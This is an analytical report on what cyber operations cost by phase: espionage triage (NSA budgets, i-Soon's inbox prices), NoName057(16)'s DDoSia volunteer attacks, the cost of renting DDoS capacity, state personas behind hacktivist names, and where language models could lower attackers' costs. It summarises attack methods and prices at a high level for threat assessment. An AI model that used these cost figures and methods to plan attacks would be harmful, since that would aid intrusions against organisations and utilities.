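The same leak gives some idea of what processing and analysis cost. According to the Daily Dot, the NSA's 2013 budget included $2.5 billion for collecting data, $1.6 billion for processing it and $1.5 billion for analysing it. Another $5.3 billion went to management, facilities and support. Excluding that, processing and analysis made up 55% of the total. US intelligence agencies as a whole spent far more on collection, $25.3 billion compared with more than $6 billion each for processing and analysis,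 according to the Pew Research Center. But much of the collection money went to the CIA and the agency that runs spy satellites, and satellites cost far more than copying email. The NSA's proportions are probably a better guide to hacking, though they also cover phone and radio interception and are 13 years old.

### i-Soon: what a stolen mailbox sold for

On 16 February 2024, somebody published more than 570 files from i-Soon, a company that hacked for Chinese government agencies. Two employees confirmed the leak, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* accuses eight of the company's staff and two Chinese police officers of hacking between 2016 and 2023. The indictment became public on 5 March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says China Paid Hackers to Target Critics, Steal Data* (2025).

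Prosecutors allege that i-Soon charged China's security ministries the equivalent of $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked, and charged extra to analyse the contents. The indictment doesn't include the price of the analysis. *A comprehensive analysis of I-Soon's commercial offering* (2024), by the French security company HarfangLab, found the same separation in i-Soon's leaked files. Customers could buy access to a network, data copied from it, or finished reports based on the data. The indictment and the leaked files are unusually direct evidence that triage is a separate service with its own price.

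The accused employees include the chief executive, the head of sales, the head of research and several hackers, but nobody described as an analyst. This is weak evidence of how many analysts i-Soon had, because people who only read stolen email are less obvious targets for a hacking prosecution. A company presentation advertised hacking teams of more than 70 people, according to *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), a series by BfV, Germany's domestic intelligence service. BfV describes their wages as low and stagnant. In a chat quoted in The Star's *Hackers for sale* (2024), an employee complained that the boss had bought a car for over a million yuan ($139,000) instead of giving the team a raise.

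### Why the price of a mailbox isn't its cost

The price a buyer pays for a hacked inbox differs from what the seller spent to hack it, partly because the price also has to cover failed attempts. In October 2017, i-Soon sent phishing emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got into none of them. The company also stole data on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer, so its asking price could change after the cost of the theft was fixed. In one chat reported by The Record, an employee who had material from NATO's secretary general suggested offering it at a lower price because he was short of money, but the client wasn't interested.

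The price also has to cover any profit and the sales staff, who made up much of two of i-Soon's three subsidiaries. It is only part of the cost to the ministry that buys the inbox, because officers also spend time choosing the target and using the results. Published prices therefore can't replace estimates of what an operation costs, such as the one experts have made for the SolarWinds espionage campaign.

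Charging by the inbox also hides the fact that the cost of reading rises much faster than the cost of theft as inboxes are added. In 2022 and 2023 i-Soon broke into a mail server of an American religious organisation and reached about 200 people's email. Once the hackers controlled the server, copying each further inbox must have cost very little, but each one would take as long to read as the first. Suppose each inbox holds 10,000 messages and a reader needs ten seconds for each message. Reading all 200 inboxes would take about 5,600 hours, or three years' work for one person. If each inbox received 50 new messages a day, three or four people would have to read full-time to keep up.

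i-Soon had to do some of this reading even to make a sale. It tried to interest state security officers in email from the New York State Assembly by showing them a message that members of a banned religious group had sent to a representative. Somebody had to find that message first. Stolen data could also answer later questions. In 2017, after i-Soon had broken into the website of a New York newspaper, a police officer asked it to identify visitors from inside China. The company went back to the data and sold the police a spreadsheet of their internet addresses.

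### Was reading the bottleneck?

HarfangLab concludes, largely from the products i-Soon sold, that the company's main problem was processing stolen data rather than breaking in. i-Soon's email analysis platform could search every message, map who wrote to whom, flag words such as "password", and sort messages with deep learning. HarfangLab reasons that an organisation would need such software only if its analysts couldn't keep up with the stolen data.

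That is plausible, but a product catalogue is indirect evidence. Many of i-Soon's customers were police forces, which need similar software for domestic cases. HarfangLab acknowledges that other suppliers may already have met the demand for hacking tools. It also found that i-Soon had trouble getting malware and couldn't find software flaws itself, so the company had bottlenecks before the theft as well. BfV adds that i-Soon struggled to find buyers for stolen data, possibly because agencies already had too much to read or because nobody wanted what i-Soon had stolen.

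Software for sorting data was cheap compared with the data. In the last part of its series, BfV gives prices of 30,000 to 800,000 yuan (about €3,500 to €103,000) for i-Soon's products. Even the most expensive product cost less than two inboxes at the top price. If agencies that could afford these tools still struggled to read the data, they probably lacked people or better software, not money for the existing tools.

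### Which costs a state can share between operations

In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Smeets (2022) lists five things a state needs for hacking: people, exploits (code that abuses a software flaw), tools, infrastructure and organisation. He is writing about military cyber commands, but spies need the same things. He also distinguishes infrastructure an attacker keeps from infrastructure it usually throws away after a failed operation. The table extends this distinction to the other four.

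| | Shared between operations | Needed again for each operation |
|---|---|---|
| People | Developers, testers, trainers | Operators' and analysts' hours, advice on a particular target |
| Exploits | Finding a flaw in a common product | Adapting the attack to the target |
| Tools | Writing and testing malware | Changes to avoid detection |
| Infrastructure | Training networks, databases of possible targets | Phishing sites, servers that control the malware |
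| Organisation | Recruitment, legal rules | Planning and approval |

Some shared costs are huge. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets says that many European practice networks cost a few million, while the US Army is investing a billion in one. Disposable items can cost much less. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent over $95,000 on the infrastructure it used against people involved in the 2016 US presidential election.

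Smeets considers people the most important of the five and exploits perhaps the least. These people include linguists and analysts who know the target's country and culture. They can reuse that knowledge from one ministry to the next, but each inbox they read leaves less time for the others. If analysts are already short of time, cheaper exploits would only add to the material they haven't read.

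### How much a ransomware crew needs to read

A ransomware crew can stop much earlier, once it has found a few files whose publication would hurt the victim and knows roughly what the victim can pay, for example from a bank balance or an insurance policy. The LockBit affiliate who attacked the Swiss IT provider needed only four days, and Cl0p needed several weeks for all its GoAnywhere victims. A spy has to keep reading, because the important memo may be in a folder they haven't opened yet.

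Ransomware crews also get quick feedback, because a victim who finds the demand too high will bargain or refuse, and the crew can then lower it. An intelligence analyst who overlooks a memo may never find out. A crew also usually reads the data only once, whereas a spy with lasting access has to keep reading. Triage should therefore take far more labour in a long espionage operation than in a typical ransomware attack, although a crew that wanted to blackmail individual employees would have to read more closely.

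### If language models did most of the reading

Suppose one stolen document in 10,000 matters, and a person paid $60 an hour takes a minute to check each one. Checking all 10,000 would cost $10,000. A language model could do it for $100, at one cent per document. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of the unimportant documents, a person would have to check about 100 of them, for another $100. The total would be $200, which is 98% less, and half of it would pay for human checking.

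How much this matters depends on what the rest of the operation costs. In the earlier example, two espionage teams each spent $200,000 per target on triage. If a model cut that by 90%, the team that spent $1 million on preparation would save 12% of its total, while the team that used borrowed relays and published attack code would save 33%.

An agency would probably use the savings to read more rather than spend less. It could search old collections again and steal data that is less likely to be useful. People of little interest to the agency would then be less safe, because their email could be read without anyone first deciding that it was worth an analyst's time. But GENIE shows that cheaper reading isn't always enough. If operators are also scarce, most implants will stay idle until AI can do the operators' work too.

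HarfangLab used machine translation and language models to work through i-Soon's Chinese files, and says such a leak would once have been very hard to analyse. But its list of victims includes a "Diplomatic Oil Service" in Kyrgyzstan and several police "postal services", which are probably mistranslations of "mail server". The Chinese abbreviation for "mail server" can also be read as "postal service", and the words for "mail" and "oil" sound the same, so a typing mistake can turn one into the other. An analyst who trusted the translation could miss that the hackers were reading a foreign ministry's email.

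Better models should make fewer mistakes of this kind, but analysts still have to judge whether an accurately translated document is true. HarfangLab had to decide whether i-Soon's marketing was honest, and it concluded that early reports had exaggerated i-Soon's ability to influence social media. An intelligence service has the same problem with documents that the target may have planted. It also has to decide whether acting on a secret is worth revealing its access. A model can help with that decision, but the answer depends on how much political risk the government will accept.

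Agencies had search and translation software long before language models, so comparing a model with reading everything by hand exaggerates the savings. i-Soon was selling its email platform by 2022, and the NSA was spending $1.6 billion a year on processing a decade earlier. If keyword search had already reduced the 10,000 documents in the example to 500, checking those by hand would cost $500, and the model would save 60% instead of 98%.

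Keyword search finds an important document only if it contains a word that somebody thought to search for. Carlini and colleagues found that a conventional tool's results collapsed when they translated the documents out of English, while a language model's barely changed. A well-equipped agency may therefore benefit mainly by finding things it used to miss, which wouldn't show up as a saving. A provincial police bureau with few linguists could make savings as well as find more. Some attackers already use AI to sort stolen data, but a fair test of uplift would compare the model with good search and translation software, using documents whose important passages contain no obvious keywords.

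## Measurements of hacktivist attacks: targets, volunteers and publicity

Unlike spies, hacktivists want an audience, so outsiders can measure much of what they do. Groups announce their attacks on the messaging service Telegram, and people who deface websites often submit the results to public archives. A group that relies on volunteers also has to tell them what to attack, and researchers can collect those instructions.

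Researchers have measured the pro-Russian group NoName057(16) in particular detail. Since March 2022, it has attacked websites in Ukraine and the countries that support Ukraine. The Council of the EU has sanctioned the group, according to Punto Informatico's *NoName057(16)*.

### How DDoSia works

NoName057(16) at first attacked from devices it had infected with malware called Bobik. In September 2022 it switched to DDoSia, a program that volunteers install on their own computers. According to *Downstream incident analysis* (2023), by Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, the group switched for economic reasons, since it no longer had to find and infect devices.

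A volunteer registers with an automated Telegram account, which sends back the program and a personal ID. The program uses the ID to log in to one of the group's control servers and downloads an encrypted list of targets. It then sends each website a stream of requests that look like those of ordinary visitors, such as searches for random letters. Each search uses some of the website's capacity, and enough searches leave none for real visitors. Volunteers need no technical skill. They can suggest targets but can't choose them, according to *Investigating the Infrastructure Behind DDoSia's Attacks*, by the internet-scanning company Censys.

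The ID also lets the group record how much each volunteer contributes. In March 2023 it offered 80,000 roubles to the top volunteer, 50,000 to the second, 20,000 to the third and another 50,000 for the next seven to share, a total of 200,000 roubles (about $2,600). Only these ten won anything, so the group used the other volunteers' computers and internet connections without paying them. Aalto University's *‘Gamified’ DDoS attacks wage psychological warfare against NATO states, finds study* reports rewards of up to $1,200. The group still recruits this way. *Russian hackers attack Europe for the Motherland* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes "Patriotic Online Games" that offered cryptocurrency for attacks on European targets.

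It does have to pay for control servers. Recorded Future's *Anatomy of DDoSia* (2025) identified 275 of them between July 2024 and July 2025. They lasted 9.3 days on average, with a median of about two days. These figures imply that six or seven were active at a time, close to the average of six that Censys found later. In November 2025 the mean lifetime was 2.5 days, and just over half the servers lasted less than 24 hours. To keep six running at that rate of turnover, the group would need about 880 servers a year. It probably rents them, so at an assumed $10 each they would cost less than $9,000. The control servers connect to a second layer, usually a single active server, which accepts connections only from them and changes much less often.

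### How the group picks targets

Recorded Future counted 3,776 different hosts (roughly, websites) on the target lists from 1 July 2024 to 14 July 2025. The median was 50 hosts a day, so the average host was a target on about five days. Government and public bodies were the targets of 41% of attacks. Ukraine accounted for 29%, followed by France, Italy and Sweden with 5% to 6% each.

The target lists change in response to political events. On 6 August 2024, when Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region, the number of targets rose to 82 from 57 the day before. Attacks on Austria stopped after the pro-Russian Freedom Party came first in the September 2024 election, then resumed in mid-November, once it was clear that the other parties would keep it out of government. Attacks on Czechia ended in January 2025, when a party that opposed sending shells to Ukraine seemed likely to win the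 next election. Novinky.cz's *Proruští hackeři chtějí ztrestat Česko za podporu Ukrajiny* reports a new wave in September 2026, which the group again justified by citing Czech support for Ukraine.

Such matches are easy to find afterwards, because there is nearly always a political event to point to. Events also seem to redirect the attacks more than they increase them. The number of different hosts averaged 576 a month and never rose above 669.

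Within a country, the group is less selective about its targets. In June 2023 it attacked Switzerland for a week, starting with the parliament, the post office and the railways. By the fifth day it was attacking the tax website of the small canton of Nidwalden. The New Zealand NCSC's *Why it matters* notes that hacktivists sometimes pick whichever victims are vulnerable and available.

Somebody probably chooses the targets by hand. New ones appear between 8 and 10 a.m. Moscow time and again at about 2 p.m., but the afternoon additions mostly stop at weekends. There are 50 targets a day, many of them repeats, so choosing them looks like a job for one or two people.

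### What the attacks on Switzerland achieved

The Swiss attacks began on 7 June 2023, as parliament discussed weapons exports and prepared for a video address by Ukraine's president on 15 June. In the main week, from 12 to 18 June, organisations reported 85 attacks to the Swiss NCSC, and NoName057(16) claimed success in 57. Most outages lasted a few hours, and the longest lasted three days. The agency's survey of victims found no lasting damage to their systems, and the worst effect they reported was annoyed customers.

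The traffic against the federal administration averaged less than 200 megabits per second, which a fast home connection can carry. It was enough because the requests required so much processing by the websites. Defenders needed about two hours to adjust their filters, which was easier because DDoSia's requests carried the same identifier throughout the campaign.

The group got the attention it wanted. The agency counted about 50 articles in print and more than 370 online, whereas each post on the group's Russian channel had only about 5,500 readers. Much of the coverage followed the agency's own press release. Coverage declined after the president's speech on 15 June, although victims reported more attacks on each of the last two days than on any earlier day that week. Journalists seem to have responded more to the political event than to the number of attacks.

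The Swiss government warned that calling the attacks "cyberwar" would exaggerate the threat and so help the attackers. By contrast, Hadi Ghanbari, who led the Aalto University study, thinks the group's real target is public trust and that organisations may help it by playing attacks down. The study counts 23 rounds of attacks on 129 Finnish organisations since January 2025, but these numbers don't show whether public trust fell.

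In ENISA's figures, 2% of attacks disrupted a service, whereas NoName057(16) claimed success in two thirds of Swiss cases. The Swiss proportion is probably too high to apply elsewhere, because the group counts a brief outage as a success and victims may not report attacks they never noticed. Even at 2%, a list of 50 targets a day would produce about one disruption a day, enough for a Telegram channel to post new screenshots regularly.

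Defenders' main expense is probably staff time. Álvarez (2025), in *Estimating the Societal Cost of DDoS Attacks*, calculates that filtering an eight-hour attack of 1.5 gigabytes per second costs $3,456, and that other costs could add 300% to 500% to that. At the traffic level measured in Switzerland, the same filtering would cost $58, less than an engineer would charge for the two hours it took to adjust the filters.

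### Operation Eastwood

From 14 to 17 July 2025, the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust coordinated Operation Eastwood against the group. Police made two arrests, searched 24 houses, disrupted more than 100 servers and warned over 1,000 supporters that they could face prosecution. They also obtained seven arrest warrants, six of them for suspects living in Russia.

The target lists stopped on 15 July and resumed on 23 July, according to Álvarez. The audience recovered much more slowly. Censys reports that the group lost a Telegram channel with more than 45,000 followers, and its replacement had only 14,000 by December. This suggests that a following is harder to replace than servers, though the number of volunteers may not have fallen by two thirds, because many followers never attack anything.

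Other groups face the same problem even without a police operation. StealthMole's *Dark Storm Team* (2026) describes a hacktivist group that also sells attacks. Telegram banned the owner's account in May 2025, and he returned with a new one the next day. That October the group lost its Telegram channel, and X reportedly banned its account at least three times in a row. Opening a new account is almost free, but followers have to find it, so the group keeps backup channels and relies on allies to share the links.

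### What the counts leave out

NoName057(16)'s target lists are a fuller record of what it tried to attack than its announcements, which cover only what it chose to publicize. SC Media's *Why the growth of Hacktivist armies should worry us all* reports that the group claimed 35 attacks in five days around the European elections of June 2024, or seven a day. Its target lists over the following year had 50 hosts a day.

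Totals also depend on what counts as one attack. The logs Álvarez analysed contain 304,659 attacks on 5,895 targets between February 2023 and July 2025, or about 344 a day. If the group attacked around 50 hosts a day, each would appear about seven times in that day's logs, probably because the logs list every method or web page separately. Even counted this way, the group's attacks are a tiny share of all DDoS attacks. NetScout, a company that monitors network traffic, recorded more than eight million in the first half of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Hacking group NoName057(16) remains the most prolific DDoS player*. Most other attackers don't advertise, so counts based on public claims will exaggerate hacktivists' share.

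Outages are hard to confirm afterwards. As proof that it has taken a website offline, NoName057(16) usually links to a service that checks whether the site responds from various countries. But a website that blocks foreign visitors to protect itself will look offline from abroad while still working normally at home.

Hacktivists also take credit for other people's attacks. In autumn 2026, unknown attackers interfered with commercial freezers in Europe and the US. According to Shakirov (2026), in *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, a Telegram news channel suggested on 3 November that NoName057(16) and an allied group were responsible. Within nine hours, NoName057(16) claimed a denial-of-service attack on Danfoss, which makes some of the equipment, and posted an AI-generated video taking credit for the freezer attacks. The group offered no evidence, but the BBC still covered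 the claim. Shakirov finds it implausible because the group normally boasts immediately.

### Defacement and leaks

A defacement replaces what a website or device displays with the attacker's message. The attacker needs some access but can choose whichever target is easiest to reach. In November 2023 a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers put an anti-Israel message on the screen of a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The town had no part in the conflict, but an Israeli company had made the controller, which was reachable from the internet and, according to US agencies, poorly protected. Most of the effort goes into finding such a device, and software can do much of the searching.

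Hack-and-leak, which means stealing data in order to publish it, costs far more. The attacker has to break into a particular organisation, find something embarrassing in the stolen files and get people to read it. The best-known case is the 2016 theft of emails from the US Democratic Party, though Russian military intelligence officers carried it out, not activists. WikiLeaks published thousands of the emails three days before the party's convention. The $95,000 that Fancy Bear spent on infrastructure for its election operations doesn't include the salaries of the people who broke in and handled the material. Hack-and-leak has the costs of an espionage operation followed by a publicity campaign, except that the attacker can stop reading the files once it has enough for a scandal.

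A supposed leak can take much less work. On the day of the freezer claims, NoName057(16) published two files that it said contained the passwords of Danfoss customers and staff. Shakirov says their authenticity still needs checking. A group can assemble such a file from passwords that others stole years ago, and news outlets may report the claim before anyone has checked it.

### What a campaign costs

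Anyone can rent a denial-of-service attack. *The ever-lower cost of launching a DDoS attack* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the security company Kaspersky identified 148 sellers. One attack costs $30 to $2,000, depending on the target and duration, and 92% of the sellers offer the kind that overloads a website with requests. Subscriptions to attack tools start at $1, according to *DARKNET DDOS ATTACKS CAN COST AS LITTLE AS USD30, KASPERSKY FINDS* (Gadgets Magazine, 2026). These are advertised prices, and buyers may not get what they pay for. Police also shut sellers down, as in a September seizure reported in *FBI takes down one of the longest-running DDoS-for-hire services* (Markovic, 2026).

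Suppose a group without volunteers wanted to repeat the main week in Switzerland, with 85 attacks in seven days. The estimate below assumes that:

- renting attack capacity costs $63.50 a day, Kaspersky's average for 2023 according to B2B Cyber Security's *IoT devices*;
- one person chooses targets and two handle publicity, all full-time at $30,000 a year, the figure used earlier for a Russian cyber expert;
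- the group already has an audience.

In the first version, the group rents separate capacity for each attack and uses it for a day. In the second, it attacks 12 websites a day, one after another, for two hours each, which is about how long the Swiss defenders needed to respond.

| | Separate rental for each attack | One rental, two hours per website |
|---|---|---|
| Attack traffic | $5,400 | $440 |
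| Choosing targets | $580 | $580 |
| Publicity | $1,150 | $1,150 |
| Total | $7,130 | $2,170 |
| Share spent on traffic | 76% | 20% |

With 370 online articles, this works out at $6 to $19 per article. At the 2026 prices per attack, the traffic alone would cost $2,550 to $170,000, but few of the Swiss websites would have needed the most expensive attacks. In 2024 Kaspersky also found botnets (networks of hijacked devices) for rent at $30 to $4,800 a month.

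A campaign might need more traffic today. Woollacott (2026), in *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’*, reports that attacks have become fewer but more intense. Abdullahi (2026), in *Pro-Russian Hackers Claim Norway's Biggest-Ever Government Cyberattack*, reports that a pro-Russian group claimed responsibility in August for the largest attack yet recorded on Digdir, Norway's digital agency.

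Volunteers may not be cheaper than renting. It is unclear how often NoName057(16) awarded its 2023 prizes. If it awarded them monthly, a week of volunteer traffic cost about $600. If it awarded them daily, a week cost $18,000, far more than either version in the table, and the group was presumably paying for more than traffic, perhaps for the appearance of a popular movement.

### Where AI could help hacktivists

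Halving the cost of traffic would save between $220 and $2,700 in this example. That could be more than a third of the total, but a group that can't find $2,700 can attack fewer websites. AI might help more by making attacks last longer. If the traffic changed every time defenders adjusted their filters, a two-hour outage could last two days. However, defenders can also use AI to adjust filters faster, and large organisations already pay specialist companies to do this.

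A language model could also read the news in dozens of countries and suggest targets every morning. This would replace about one staff member at a group that already reacts to events the day they happen.

AI's effect on publicity is harder to judge. The freezer video shows that AI can produce material quickly, and better translations might reach more people. But the Swiss coverage faded while the attacks continued, so producing more posts won't necessarily attract more attention.

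The largest change would come if AI allowed hacktivists to carry out attacks they can't manage now. A group like NoName057(16) already has an audience, which is hard to build, but has shown little ability to break into well-defended organisations. With a model that could break in and then find the most embarrassing messages in a stolen mailbox, the group could move from flooding websites to real leaks. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated a small part of this when they used a model to find an affair in the Enron emails. An assessor concerned about hacktivists would therefore learn little from asking a model to flood a website. It would be more useful to test whether the model can help an unskilled person get into a poorly protected system, and whether it can pick out the emails a journalist would want to print.

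## Attribution evidence: states behind hacktivist and criminal names

NoName057(16) presents itself as a movement of Russian patriots, but US prosecutors say it was a covert project run in part by an organisation created on the orders of Russia's president. If they are right, the group is at least partly a persona, a public name that another organisation acts behind. A persona can make a profile of costs by phase misleading, because outsiders see what the public group spends but may miss what its sponsor pays for.

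### How a persona changes the costs

Suppose an intelligence service spends $250,000 breaking into a company and $45,000 searching its files. It then spends $5,000 publishing the most embarrassing ones on the website of a supposed activist group. (These figures are invented.) Publicity is less than 2% of the total, although it looks like the group's main expense. Halving the cost of the break-in would cut the total by 42%.

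A state can also subsidise people who do most of the work themselves. In the earlier estimate for the attacks on Switzerland, renting separate capacity for each attack cost $5,400 out of $7,130. If a state paid the rent, the group's own costs would fall to $1,730, two thirds of it for publicity. The whole operation would still cost only $7,130, so state backing need not involve expensive tools or skilled intruders.

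A persona may also reduce the expected political damage from exposure. In an earlier example, a government faced a 20% risk of an exposure it would pay $10 million to avoid. If a $5,000 persona cut the risk to 10%, the expected saving would be $1 million, more than three times the cost of the invented operation above. *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high* (Cole, 2026) reports figures from the risk firm Dragonfly that fit this reasoning. Russian officers carried out 64% of Russia-linked hybrid incidents in Europe before 2022, but fewer than one in ten since 2024. These incidents include arson and assassination plots, so the proportions for hacking alone may differ. Russia also had fewer officers to send, because European governments had expelled about half of those working under diplomatic cover. Russia's foreign minister denies that the country is waging hybrid war.

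### The December 2025 charges

In December 2025 the Justice Department announced two indictments of Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian accused of helping both NoName057(16) and Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR). Prosecutors allege that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, founded, funded and directed CARR. They also allege that at least one GRU officer, using the name "Cyber_1ce_Killer", told CARR's leaders what kinds of victims to attack, and that the GRU paid for criminal services, including subscriptions to denial-of-service attacks. At times CARR had more than 100 members, some of them minors, and over 75,000 followers on Telegram.

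The indictment summary doesn't give the amount the GRU paid, but it could have been small. At Kaspersky's 2023 average of $63.50 a day, renting attack capacity for a year would cost about $23,000, less than the $30,000 salary used earlier for a Russian cyber expert.

CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an advisory the FBI and its partners published the same day, adds that CARR publicised information leaked from break-ins by suspected Russian state hackers. In those cases the state would have borne the cost of the intrusion, while CARR brought the leaks to an audience.

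NoName057(16) seems to have had a different sponsor. According to the advisory, the group was created by staff at the Center for the Study and Network Monitoring of the Youth Environment (CISM), whose official job is keeping young Russians safe online. The advisory also credits them with developing DDoSia, paying for the servers, running Telegram channels and choosing the targets. New targets appear at regular hours, which fits this account, though a volunteer with a steady routine could keep the same hours. If the advisory is right, CISM paid for almost everything except the volunteers' computers and internet connections.

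CARR's most harmful attacks probably needed even less money. According to the advisory, groups search the internet for the control screens of industrial equipment, get in with weak or default passwords, change settings and record the result. They often research the company only after they have left, so choosing targets takes almost no effort. An attack on a meat plant near Los Angeles spoiled more than 2,000 pounds of meat, according to Meduza's *Russia-linked hackers are exploiting poorly secured industrial systems* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. In the Danish village of Tureby, where the water system's password was 1234, an attack cut off water to 450 homes.

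CISA and its partners say these groups frequently misunderstand the equipment and can't predict how much damage they will do. An engineer working for a state could supply the missing knowledge. An AI model that could explain an unfamiliar control screen might also supply it, which would help a group that can already get in but can't reliably cause the damage it wants.

### Allegations, sanctions and convictions

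Officials use several kinds of finding to link a group to a state, and they require different amounts of proof.

| Finding | Who makes it | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence assessment | Security agencies | Their own judgement, often based on secret sources | The GRU "likely" supported CARR's creation |
| Sanction | A government or the Council of the EU | Stated reasons, but no trial | EU sanctions on CARR members in July 2026 |
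| Indictment | In these US cases, a grand jury | Probable cause, usually after hearing only the prosecution | The charges against Dubranova |
| Conviction | A court | A guilty plea or proof beyond reasonable doubt | Would follow a guilty verdict against Dubranova |

Dubranova pleaded not guilty in both cases, and her trials were due to begin in February and April 2026. In November, The New Voice of Ukraine's *Low-skill pro-Russian hackers sabotage Western plants, water utilities* (2026) still described her as facing more than 30 years in prison, which suggests that neither case had reached a verdict.

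Even convicting Dubranova might reveal little about how CARR broke into its targets. The New Voice of Ukraine, also summarising Bloomberg, reports that she designed graphics, set videos of attacks to hard rock and traded in stolen databases. She is in custody because Polish authorities caught her. The US sanctioned CARR's alleged leader and main hacker in July 2024, and in December 2025 it was still offering a reward for information about people linked to the group. The people prosecutors can reach aren't necessarily those doing the most demanding work.

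Indictments also undercount attacks, because prosecutors don't need to list every attack to support a charge. SecurityWeek reports that the NoName057(16) indictment covers more than 1,500 attacks, while the group's target lists contained 3,776 different hosts in roughly a year. The US is also unlikely to indict its own hackers or those of a close ally, so the number of indictments can't show how often different states use personas.

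Intelligence assessments can cover people beyond the reach of a court, but outsiders often can't check the findings. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Russia is responsible for destructive and disruptive cyber-attacks against Denmark* (2025) blames Russia for the attack on the Tureby water system without giving evidence. The agency's head said he was "very confident" of the link, according to SpaceWar. Agencies have good reason to protect their sources, but readers can't tell whether his confidence rests on intercepted messages or public Telegram posts, so they can't judge how strong the evidence is.

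### Who controls Z-Pentest?

The group that attacked Tureby calls itself Z-Pentest, and officials disagree about its relationship with the Russian state. The EU's account is in *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (Council of the European Union, 2026).

| Source | Account of Z-Pentest |
|---|---|
| Justice Department, December 2025 | Another name for CARR, which the GRU founded, funded and directed |
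| CISA and partners, December 2025 | A separate group without GRU involvement, formed in September 2024 partly because CARR's administrators wanted more money and support |
| Danish Defence Intelligence Service, December 2025 | A group with links to the Russian state, which uses it in a hybrid war |
| Council of the EU, July 2026 | A group of members from CARR and NoName057(16); the entry doesn't mention GRU control |

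The FBI investigated the criminal cases and also co-wrote the advisory, so the differences between the first two accounts can't easily be explained by their coming from different agencies. The Danes may know of a link to another part of the state, or of a later one. The New Voice of Ukraine reports that in June 2025 Z-Pentest announced a partnership with Sandworm, a GRU hacking unit. But according to the advisory, such groups regularly exaggerate, and claiming a famous partner would attract attention.

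The disagreement affects the attribution of the November 2024 attack on the meat plant, which took place two months after Z-Pentest was formed. The Justice Department attributes the attack to CARR. If CISA's chronology is correct, CARR's administrators had already fallen out with the GRU over funding by then.

The answer matters less for estimating costs. Z-Pentest kept CARR's methods, so those methods evidently didn't depend on GRU money. The group also largely avoids denial-of-service attacks, which the GRU had paid for. CISA and its partners think Z-Pentest chose industrial break-ins to get more media attention. Losing the subscriptions may have been another reason.

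### Handala and Predatory Sparrow

Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian hacktivist group but seems to follow the first arrangement, in which a state does the hacking. According to SecurityWeek, researchers widely regard it as a cover for Void Manticore, a hacking group under Iran's intelligence ministry. On 11 March 2026, Handala claimed a destructive attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company. The Record reports that the group claimed to have wiped thousands of devices and published files from the company.

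Eight days later the Justice Department announced that it had seized four websites. It said Iran's intelligence ministry had used them to claim attacks, publish stolen data and threaten opponents. FBI investigators linked the sites through shared leak pages, Iranian internet addresses and common methods. Two of the sites belonged to another supposed hacktivist group, which in 2022 had claimed thefts from the Albanian government. Recorded Future (2026) describes the ministry's personas as operational "brands". A service with several brands can aim each one at a different audience while using the same hackers for all.

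The seizure affected only Handala's website, the cheapest part of the operation. The site was working again a day later, according to CP24's *Iran-linked hackers restore website after U.S. seizes domains* (2026). NoName057(16) had much more trouble replacing its Telegram audience after the 2025 police operation. Even if Handala lost its audience too, the ministry would still have its hackers and any access they had gained.

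Media reports have long linked Predatory Sparrow, a persona that attacks Iran, to Israel, whose government has not confirmed a connection. In June 2025, during the war between the two countries, the group claimed an attack on Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The attackers sent more than $90 million to addresses from which nobody could recover it. A criminal would have tried to keep the money. Destroying it fits a state sponsor that didn't need to recover the cost of the break-in, but it could also fit committed activists, so it doesn't show who funded the attack.

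### When states and criminals overlap

Some hackers who work for states also make money for themselves. In August 2024, US agencies described an Iranian group that stole information for the government and also helped ransomware affiliates in return for a share of the ransom. The FBI thought the government probably hadn't approved the ransomware work, because the hackers worried that the government might monitor their cryptocurrency. Extortion costs less if the state has already paid for the access. In the earlier worked example, an affiliate who didn't have to pay for getting in or moving through the network would spend $8,000 per victim instead of $20,000.

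North Korea's hackers steal money for the state. The FBI blamed them for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. The attackers first compromised a supplier whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, which required the kind of careful preparation an espionage operation might need. Afterwards they had to launder the money through thousands of cryptocurrency addresses. They did not have to negotiate a ransom or read stolen email, so the operation would not fit the usual cost profile of either espionage or ransomware.

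States can also buy from the same suppliers as criminals. The Council says customers have used Lumma, malware that steals passwords and other data, for both theft and espionage. A state that rents such a tool shares the development cost with criminal customers. The GRU has also set up its own suppliers. According to the Council, a GRU officer's company, Impuls, provided cover, servers and payments for cyberattacks and helped the agency work with outside hackers.

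A shared supplier doesn't prove that a state directs the criminals who use it. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says the July sanctions covered a network acting under Russia's direction or "in support of its strategic objectives". Those sanctioned include Vitaly Kovalev, a senior figure in Conti. In its reasons for listing him, the Council describes ransomware and economic damage but doesn't mention a link to the state.

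### Should assessors keep the labels?

Given these uncertainties, assessors could drop the labels "state", "criminal" and "hacktivist" and classify operations by their goal and resources, perhaps using RAND's capability tiers to describe the resources. The strongest reason to do this is that an assessor can test the skills an operation needs without knowing who paid for it. Whoever is behind Z-Pentest, its attackers have to find a poorly protected control screen and work out what the controls do. Labels can also mislead. Anyone who accepted Handala's description of itself might conclude that ordinary hacktivists can wipe thousands of devices at a multinational company.

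The alternative is to keep the labels because intent helps predict which phases matter. This is especially useful before an attacker's goal is visible. Suppose an intruder has used a stolen password to enter a water company's network but has done nothing since. A ransomware crew would probably soon look for systems to encrypt, while a state might keep the access for years in case of war. Intent also affects how much a saving helps an attacker, since cheaper break-ins do little for an intelligence service that is short of analysts.

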